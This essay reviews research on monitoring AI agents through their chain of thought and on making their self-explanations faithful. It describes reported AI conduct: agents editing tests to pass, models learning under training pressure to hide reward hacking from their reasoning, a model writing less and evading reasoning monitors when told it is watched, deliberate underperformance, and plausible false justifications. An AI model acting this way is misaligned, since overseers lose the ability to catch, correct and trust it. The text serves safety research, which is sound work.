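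Guan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. These included OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking and o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some open models. Monitors that saw only the agents' actions and answers did much worse than monitors that saw only the chain of thought, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning also tended to make models easier to monitor. Developers could therefore often replace a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would perform similarly and be easier to monitor, but it would use more computing power.

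All of these models are now old. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Weaknesses of these tests

A monitorability score is only as accurate as the labels it is based on, and it is often hard to tell from an agent's output whether the agent did what the monitor is looking for. For example, Guan and colleagues secretly gave agents a harmful side task and asked monitors to detect it. The monitors often flagged agents that had attempted the task and failed. These flags counted as false alarms under the labels, though a developer would want to know about the attempts. The researchers removed some of these cases as a short-term fix.

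The intervention tests are also lenient. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. Out of 100 runs with the hint, it follows the hint in 80 and guesses the same answer in 5. An experimenter who knows only the two percentages can be sure that the hint influenced just 60 answers, so the researchers give a monitor full marks on this part of the score if it flags 60 of the 85. Such a monitor would miss at least 20 of the 80 real cases. The researchers chose the lower figure because they can't tell which individual answers the hint produced, but this means a monitor with a high score can still miss many real cases.

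A more general criticism is that agents may behave differently in tests. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that test results could then overestimate or underestimate how often a model misbehaves in real use. According to Exame (2026), OpenAI found that six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it analysed.

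Surprisingly, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how a test worked respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

### When the reasoning made a reviewer worse

In an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which the older GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame's report on OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2. Guan and colleagues' earlier results, in contrast, suggest that a reviewer should always see the reasoning.

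OpenAI doesn't disclose how many records were in the comparison, so outsiders can't calculate how precise these percentages are. It also doesn't explain why the reviewer got worse. The simulation involved no real systems, and the result applies to one reviewer and one agent.

The change is still large by Guan and colleagues' measure. The reviewer missed 51% of violations when it also saw the reasoning, so it could score at most 0.49, even with no false alarms. It caught 81% of violations when it saw only the actions. Adding the reasoning could therefore have improved its score only if the actions alone had led it to raise false alarms on more than about 40% of innocent records.

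The most natural explanation is that the reasoning gave the reviewer plausible excuses. In AISI's earlier simulations, Astra justified actions outside its scope as not dangerous or not forbidden. A reviewer that saw only the attack would have had to judge it for itself, but one that also read such a justification could have accepted that justification. This is what Jacovi and Goldberg feared when they called a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026, *Science News*) cites new research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

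There are other possible explanations. AISI points out that models from the same family may have the same blind spots, so a newer Astra may be unusually likely to accept an older Astra's arguments. The extra text may also have distracted the reviewer from the actions. Researchers could test for distraction by replacing the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, as Mendi and Bent did. They could test for shared blind spots by using another company's model as the reviewer. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

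Both sets of results can be right. Reasoning helps a monitor when it contains an admission, such as the remark that a trick was "arguably cheating", but it can hurt when it contains a defence, and a reader can't know in advance which it will contain.

### How much to rely on monitoring

Official guidance has become more cautious. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. It still recommends monitoring to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies in time for automatic safeguards or a person to step in. It defines monitorability in terms of an agent's actions, outputs and "other available evidence", so an agent's account of itself is only part of what a monitor should consider. It notes that the possible harm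 grows with the agent's access and the importance of its task. An explanation good enough for a small bug fix may therefore be inadequate for an agent working on a power grid.

The outlook for monitoring seems to be getting worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that monitoring depends on as AISI tested new models before release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, but regards this as an additional layer of protection and relies mainly on making the model behave well.

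The reviewing result also suggests that the user of a coding agent should look at which files it changed before reading why it changed them. If a reviewer flags an edit after seeing only the actions, a good explanation shouldn't be enough to cancel the flag. An organisation could have one reviewer see only the actions and another see the reasoning as well, then investigate anything either flags. In the AISI simulation, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, though people would have had more false alarms to investigate.

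## How training changes the tie between reasons and behaviour

How much a reader can learn from an agent's reasoning depends partly on the agent's training. Reinforcement learning shapes the reasoning text as well as the agent's other behaviour. Developers can score only the agent's results, or they can also score its reasoning text.

### What each kind of reward does

Suppose developers train the coding agent on tasks where it can edit the test file. In the table, passing the tests earns one point. Some developers add a point if a rater likes the agent's stated reasons, and others subtract one if the agent states a bad intention in its reasoning.

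| What the agent does and writes | Result only | Result plus approval | Result minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program and says so | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Edits the tests and writes that it only wants a pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the tests and writes that they were out of date | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If training rewards only the result, an agent that tampers gets the same reward whether it states its purpose openly or disguises it. Its reasoning can therefore take whatever form helps it do the task. On a hard task, that reasoning will usually include some of the steps the agent actually uses to reach the result.

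Rewarding models for their answers doesn't make their reasoning honest. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of writing that they had followed the cue. Following the cue took no reasoning, so the reward didn't depend on what they wrote.

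When approval adds a point to the reward, disguised tampering earns more reward than open tampering. The rater can judge only whether the stated reasons sound right, so training favours plausible reasons, whether or not they are the real ones.

An agent can avoid the penalty by leaving the tests alone or by editing them without writing down why. If it can't repair the program, it can still earn the point only by editing the tests and omitting or disguising its reason. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising bad intentions in an agent's reasoning can stop it from stating them without stopping the misbehaviour.

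Google has since reported a related effect in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The report analyses a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning text. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google did not use the run for any released model.

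These rates show how such training makes the agent's reasoning weaker evidence of what it did. Suppose the coding agent tampers in 50 of every 1,000 sessions and never confesses to tampering it didn't do. At Google's starting rate, its reasoning would reveal about 44 of the 50, and a session with innocent-looking reasoning would have a 0.6% chance of hiding tampering. At the final rate, its reasoning would reveal about 32, and that chance would rise to 1.9%. A developer who counted admissions would think the agent had improved, although it tampered just as often and its innocent-looking reasoning was three times as likely to hide tampering.

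Training can also change a model's reasoning when no grader checks it for bad intentions. Developers often subtract a "KL penalty" from the reward. This penalty grows as the model's text becomes less like what the original model would have written. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at AISI, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit the weaknesses anyway. The model trained with the penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the one trained without it reasoned openly. Perhaps the original model would rarely have written about cheating after being asked not to cheat, so the penalty discouraged such text. This compares only two training runs, so the difference could have another cause.

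### When checkable answers improve the explanation

Software can check answers in mathematics, coding and some other tasks, so developers can reward correct results without judging the reasoning. Guan and colleagues, among others, had noticed that models often become more monitorable early in this kind of training, although developers don't reward it directly. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested when this happens.

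They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on mathematics, code, science and instruction following. They then tested the models, mainly by planting hints, and scored them with Guan and colleagues' monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 1. The table averages the two models' results on code, science and general questions.

| Training tasks | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
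|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instructions only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are somewhat flattering because they record the best point each model reached. Most of the gain came early, and it depended heavily on the tasks. Training Qwen3-4B on science even made it slightly less monitorable on science questions, and much less monitorable on code questions and in tests for deliberate underperformance.

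Instruction-following tasks also helped when they came last. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of task and then for 600 on instructions. Qwen3-4B scored 0.639, compared with 0.542 without any instruction tasks, and the DeepSeek model scored 0.566, compared with 0.420. These models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, but the small later gains in the table suggest that extra steps alone would not have produced these scores.

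The correlation between the models' capability and their monitorability varied by model and subject, and was sometimes negative. Training only on instructions made the DeepSeek model more monitorable but considerably worse at other tasks.

Xiong and colleagues also examined what was changing inside the models. Monitorability tended to rise as responses became less varied, perhaps because the models settled into a few reasoning patterns that were easier to monitor. It also rose as the models gave more weight to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. But it tended to fall as the models gave more weight to their reasoning while answering, which is the opposite of what one would expect if monitorability rose because the reasoning had more influence over the answer.

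This could produce what Xiong and colleagues call a "false sense of monitorability". The hints are in the prompt, so a model that pays closer attention to the prompt may mention them more often even if its answer depends less on its reasoning. A coding agent might get better at citing the user's instructions without becoming more open about its purpose.

To check for this, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and tested whether the answer changed with it. In Qwen3-4B, this measure and the monitorability score rose together on most tasks, so the gains seem to be at least partly real. The DeepSeek model's results were less consistent.

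Problem difficulty and the length limit during training also affected the DeepSeek model's score when it trained on mathematics. Its average score was 0.39 after training on easy problems but 0.21 after training on problems it could solve no more than half the time. The model rarely earned a reward on the harder problems, so it had little chance to develop consistent reasoning. Doubling the length limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, though accuracy improved slightly. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning makes a model easier to monitor, but they varied how long finished models reasoned, not the limit during training.

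Both models were also less monitorable on harder test questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model relies on the hint when it can't work out the answer. The drop in monitorability need not conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that answers depend more on the written reasoning when questions are hard, because a model can depend on its text and still fail to mention a hint.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

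OpenAI has a policy against scoring the reasoning text of the models it trains, because this could teach them to write misleading reasoning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a new automated system found the mistake in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. OpenAI found "no clear reductions" in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

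OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and edited it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the graders were language models that scored the agents' work and could see their chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, such a grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

OpenAI had two main arguments that the harm was small. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and Guan and colleagues' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability unaffected, but did not repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning and found no change in the properties it looked at, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of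 these experiments involved more graded samples than any released model had.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, but described a harmful effect that this evidence might not show. Suppose the model wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and the grader gave only those attempts a lower score. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall (the review says 150, apparently an arithmetic error). Such rare cases would hardly affect the average scores, and the monitorability score wouldn't change if the model still reasoned openly about everything else. But the model might learn never to mention that goal. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

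Even a tiny share of such a large training run could matter. The reviewer guessed the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the graded attempts, about 1.5 billion tokens would have put pressure on what the model wrote. That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure damages reasoning.

The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused, and that there was perhaps a 3% chance the models had learned to hide concerning thoughts. Even if they had, their reasoning would probably still reveal a damaging action as they planned it. A monitor could then still catch the coding agent editing the tests, but developers would have lost an early sign of why it might do so.

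This assessment also depends on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer found the case reasonable if one assumes the best about what OpenAI left out, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes OpenAI reported only favourable evidence.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake, exposing the reasoning to graders in 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning when it argues that its models are safe. The mistake therefore weakens Anthropic's safety case less than it would weaken one that depended on such reasoning.

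Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on these accidents. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which could pass on any habit the older models have of hiding things. Training on final answers can also change the reasoning, even if no grader sees that reasoning. For example, an agent that learns to write reassuring reports may also start to reason in a reassuring way.

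### OpenAI's study of what makes models harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines four influences: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text; the network's architecture; reinforcement learning; and training data written by other models. OpenAI did not measure monitorability directly. It used two indirect measures:

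- No-CoT capability is how well a model can solve problems without writing a chain of thought. If it needs no written steps, a reader may have nothing to check.
- CoT controllability is how well a model can alter its chain of thought. A model with more control might be better able to keep its purpose out of the text.

Pretraining affected the first measure. Models that were better at predicting text could also solve more without writing. OpenAI measures prediction by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of *N* tokens:

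perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a probability of one half would give a perplexity of 2. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test text was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8. Developers also want pretraining to lower perplexity, so they can't easily avoid this effect.

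Some architectural changes also improved models' ability to reason without writing out their steps, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, describes over 13,000 tasks that pair a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. None of the 13 models followed the instruction more than 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow it, but still didn't correct the failure. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced control over the reasoning by more than a factor of ten. This differs from an earlier finding about reinforcement learning, so the effect seems to depend on what the training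 rewards.

Control has since increased sharply. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Cheng says that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more control than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

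OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still do so, as most of the models did in Dhoot and colleagues' puzzles. A model that can write in lower case on request may lack the ability or inclination to hide a goal. OpenAI acknowledged in March that an ideal test would check whether models that had developed bad goals could hide those goals from a monitor. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's later tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

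Even so, OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent. More direct tests of Astra support this. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that its reasoning was being monitored. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning text. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, describes it as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

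### Whether efficiency justifies sparser reasoning

A company that answers millions of requests can save a lot of money and respond to users faster if its models reach the same answers with less written reasoning. But longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so developers have a commercial reason to choose models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

Astra's architecture makes this choice more pressing. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Astra uses "recurrent depth", passing information through some layers of the network more than once before writing a token. A network with 100 layers that runs them all twice might reason almost as well as one with 200 layers, while using less memory. In one independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing out its reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved half of the tasks, Astra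 would solve about 90%.

In the earlier example of a calculation with 100 successive steps, a model with 42 layers had to write down an intermediate result at least twice. If it uses every layer twice, it can do 84 steps at a time and needs to write down a result only once. If it uses every layer three times, it can do 126 steps, so it doesn't need to write down any intermediate results.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics in September that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has also said that Astra is harder to monitor because it is more capable, not because of recurrent depth. This is plausible, since better prediction alone improves a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps. If OpenAI is right, removing the repeated layers would not make Astra as readable as its predecessors. But an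 OpenAI study found two months later that some architectural changes also improve this ability, and a company can decide not to make such changes.

The critics include three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, among them Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter, they argued that companies should not make models harder to monitor while still relying on monitoring for safety. They believe this campaign led to their dismissal. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

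The two sides agree on a good deal. Korbak, Balesni and Pachocki all worked on the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki has also warned against a race towards models that can't be monitored. According to Free Press Journal, he wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that none of them will cross until they understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone for that progress is a successor to reasoning monitors.

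They differ mainly over what a company should do until there is such an agreement. OpenAI can argue that if it held back alone, less careful competitors might build the same models. The company can also say that Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's simulation of coding work. But good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence when the model's reasoning reveals less about why it behaved well. The critics' case is therefore strongest against more aggressive looping in future models, which could reduce the need for written reasoning much further than Astra's looping has.

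Outsiders can't easily check how much hidden reasoning a company's models can do. Redwood Research has proposed a way to calculate "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of steps a model can compute without writing readable text, and wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. With such figures, people could test Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 and see how the next model differs. The loss of monitorability may also be partly reversible, since Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, restored some of it to models whose reasoning earlier training had compressed or distorted.

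For a small bug fix, the user loses little from sparser reasoning, because the changed files show most of what matters. The loss could be far greater after a serious incident. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been able to plan with fewer written steps, the logs would still have shown what they did, but much less of what they were trying to achieve.

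## Methods for getting truer explanations

Developers have tried several ways to make a model's explanations match what produced its behaviour. Some methods let the model act only on what it has written. Others train it to explain itself more accurately, which requires a way to tell true explanations from false ones. Rater approval can't provide this because it rewards reasons that merely sound right. In the running example, a method might expose the edit to the tests, the purpose behind it, or neither, but the purpose is much harder to expose than the edit.

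### Running the stated plan

In 2023 Lyu and colleagues proposed Faithful CoT. As Young describes it, a language model translates a question into a program, and separate software runs the program to get the answer. Suppose someone asks what 12 tickets cost at £8 each with a 25% discount. The model writes 12 × 8 × 0.75 as a line of Python, and Python returns 72. Because Python computes the answer from the formula, the model can't reach the answer some other way and then write a formula to fit it.

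This method needs no signal to separate true accounts from false ones, because the answer comes only from the stated steps. But it doesn't guarantee that the model translates the problem into a program faithfully. If the user had hinted that the answer was 96, the model might have left out the discount, and the program would have returned 96 with no trace of the hint. Young also notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, which often can't be translated into symbols.

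A coding agent could work in a similar way by listing exact file changes for separate software to make. To edit the tests, the agent would have to list the edit, so the user could stop it in advance. But an entry such as "change the expected total to 105" wouldn't show whether the agent believed the old total was out of date.

A looser approach is to reward a model for depending on its own reasoning. Mendi and Bent tried this with a conversation assistant, but the training didn't make it depend more on its reasoning or improve its decisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the assistant scored 0.536 before training and 0.549 after, a difference no larger than they saw between repeated runs. This was partly because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem. When every attempt makes the same wrong decision, none earns more reward than the others, so the model learns nothing.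 A version trained to decide without reasoning scored 0.620, but its decisions came with no explanation to read.

### Teaching a model to credit a cue

Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to prevent this by teaching a model to credit cues before any such reward could shape its behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and prepared the training examples as follows:

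1. Ask multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that points to a wrong answer.
2. If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning didn't say so, have Claude Sonnet 4 edit the model's uncued reasoning so that it credits the cue and gives the cued answer.
3. If the cue changed nothing, use the model's uncued reasoning as it is.

The signal is whether the answer changes when the researchers remove the cue. They used two cues at this stage. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the wrong answers that seven cues pointed to. Five of these cues were new, and the reward depended only on the model's answer.

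For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on the original model and on a version they had trained to ignore cues. Afterward, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time. The table gives averages for the five new cues. A case is undetected if the model follows the cue without acknowledging its influence.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Disclosure rate before | Disclosure rate after | Undetected cases after |
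|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| To credit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Before reinforcement learning, training the model to ignore cues looked like the best method, and only 2.5% of the model's answers were undetected cases. The model then learned from the reward to follow cues again, and it almost never mentioned them.

The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because by the end the model said the cue had influenced its answer almost every time. Turpin and colleagues scored how well these admissions distinguished cases where the cue had mattered from cases where it hadn't, with 50% equivalent to guessing. The score peaked at 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57%. They point out that always admitting the cue's influence was right in their experiment, because the model had learned to follow every cue. The admissions also became less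 informative. Early ones often named the answer the model would have given without the cue, while later ones mostly just mentioned a hint.

When Turpin and colleagues left three cues out of the reinforcement learning as well, the model's rate of undetected cases was still only 15%, against 63% and 66% for the other two models. But the new cues resembled the old ones, and they warn that the model might not mention a more unusual exploit. They also worry that, on harder tasks, encouraging a model to write about loopholes could lead it to find more of them.

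This method might well have exposed the edited tests. An unlocked test file is part of the agent's surroundings, much like a cue, and developers could lock it to see whether the agent's behavior changed. An agent trained on such cases might write "the test file is open, so I can change the expected result". That would reveal the loophole, and a reader could guess that the agent wanted only a pass, though the agent would not have said so.

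### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes a confession after its answer. In it, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grading model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. The confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn more by admitting it.

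In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word sentence, apparently to satisfy a grader that wouldn't count the words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the confession rate depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would have confessed to 91% of its violations if it broke instructions in half the cases, but only 56% if it broke them in a tenth.

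In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak, easily fooled model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the grader, and its answers got worse while appearing to improve. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a coherent invented one.

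That is plausible for a word count or a file edit, which leaves evidence in the record, but much less convincing for a motive. An agent can write "The expected results were out of date" as easily as "I only wanted a pass", and the grading model may have no way to check which is true. Training could therefore make confessions honest about what the agent did but only plausible about why it did it.

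OpenAI says almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. It calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data. Confessions still worked when the model answered without a chain of thought, an encouraging result that matters more as models write down less of their reasoning.

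A confession would probably have revealed that the agent edited the tests, because it has to cover implicit instructions, and "repair the program, not the tests" is an obvious one. However, an agent might report that it had complied if it sincerely thought the tests were out of date, or if it had convinced itself of this as an excuse.

### Planting preferences and asking for them

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted the real reasons for a model's decisions so that they would know them in advance. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos that differ in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The character prefers the option with the higher total after each attribute is multiplied by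 its weight.

They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained them. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the planted weights. In separate sessions, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, they asked the models how heavily each attribute counted.

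An invented set of answers for Macbeth shows how to compare the two.

| Attribute | Weight in the model's choices | Weight the model reports | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 40 | −1,600 |
| Natural light | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Quiet | −60 | −80 | 4,800 |
| Walkability | 20 | −20 | −400 |

Write *x* for the weights in the choices and *y* for the reported ones. Both columns average zero here, so the correlation is:

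*r* = sum of *xy* / √(sum of *x*² × sum of *y*²) = 5,600 / √(9,600 × 10,400) = 0.56

A perfect report would score 1, and an unrelated one would score about 0. This report scores 0.56. It is right that Macbeth likes space and dislikes quiet, but it gets the direction of two other preferences wrong. If two condos differed only in ceiling height, someone relying on the report would predict the wrong choice.

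Plunkett and colleagues found a correlation over all 500 weights of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, scored 0.10 and −0.01 when asked the same questions, so the reports weren't just sensible guesses about what people like.

They then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested 100 new characters with no planted weights, for whom the models relied on their own ideas of what each character would want.

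| Weights | GPT-4o, before and after training | GPT-4o-mini, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.50, 0.75 |
| Not planted | 0.46, 0.71 | 0.40, 0.70 |

For comparison, the highest correlation that researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

The second row suggests that the training carries over to preferences nobody planted, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because a model could use common sense to work out what a typical character would want in a home, whereas it couldn't guess random weights. Plunkett and colleagues also didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Learning the preferences might have taught the models matching descriptions as a side effect. The study covered only choices between options with a few measurable attributes.

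That last limit matters for the coding agent. Someone could ask it to rate how much it cared about a working program, passing tests and the user's approval, but they would first have to think of passing tests as something the agent might want for its own sake. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model will report a weight that it has an incentive to hide.

### Learning from experiments on the model

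Researchers can also get correct answers by experimenting on a model and recording what happens. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the results of such experiments. In one, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question and asked what would happen to the answer without it. In another, they gave the model a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and checked whether the answer changed from France.

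The model under study was Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each explainer predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

| Experiment | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Replacing internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Training made a large difference, as the untrained model rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. Li and colleagues take the copy's advantage over Llama as evidence of privileged access, since both learned from the same kind of data.

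Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to describe it, so the copy was not strictly explaining itself, and the training may have changed how the copy behaves. A company could still supply such an explainer alongside its agent. Li and colleagues say that people should always check its explanations by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high, and they warn that better self-knowledge might make a misaligned model better at deceiving people.

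Karvonen and colleagues tested a similar method on behaviour from real conversations. They trained models to predict whether a proposed edit to a prompt would change the models' behaviour. The predictions improved on new conversations, on prompts from an automated tool for provoking misbehaviour, and on planted hints, none of which had been in the training data. But Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B did as well when trained to predict each other's behaviour as when trained to predict their own. This contradicts Li and colleagues' finding of privileged access, even though the two studies used almost the same pair of models.

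Predicting the effect of one edit is also much narrower than explaining a decision. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations, with mixed results. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 went from 59% to 68% accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve. For other behaviour, the explanations helped weaker models predict what the target model would do but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

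This method suits the edited tests quite well, because a question about purpose can be asked as a prediction. A user could ask, "If the tests had already passed but the bug remained, would you have kept working?" A reliable "no" would show that the agent only wanted the tests to pass. Developers could rerun coding sessions with the tests already passing and build such training questions from them. So far, though, this training hasn't clearly made models answer better than a strong outside model that reads the transcript.

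### An add-on that makes a model describe its habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model to make it describe what it has learned. They first made hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit. One introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another always chose the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter to make each version state its habit, and used a second round of training to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

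The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter found the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. This measure is generous because the investigator made ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right.

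False reports are a more serious problem in another of their tests. AISI had trained two models to underperform deliberately, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' responses described some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not deliberately underperform. If 5% of models underperformed deliberately, one such response would raise the probability that a given model does so from 5% to only about 10%.

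An adapter is better suited to finding a general tendency than to explaining one edit. It might get the coding agent to say "I change tests when I can't make them pass", and the user would then know to check the test file. But that wouldn't show whether the agent had changed a test this time, or why.

### Comparing stated reasons with the network

Developers could check the agent's stated reason against what is happening inside the network, instead of training the agent to explain itself. In 2026, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders made this easier to try by putting activations into words. If the agent said the tests were out of date, a developer could read the descriptions from the moment of the edit and see whether they matched that reason.

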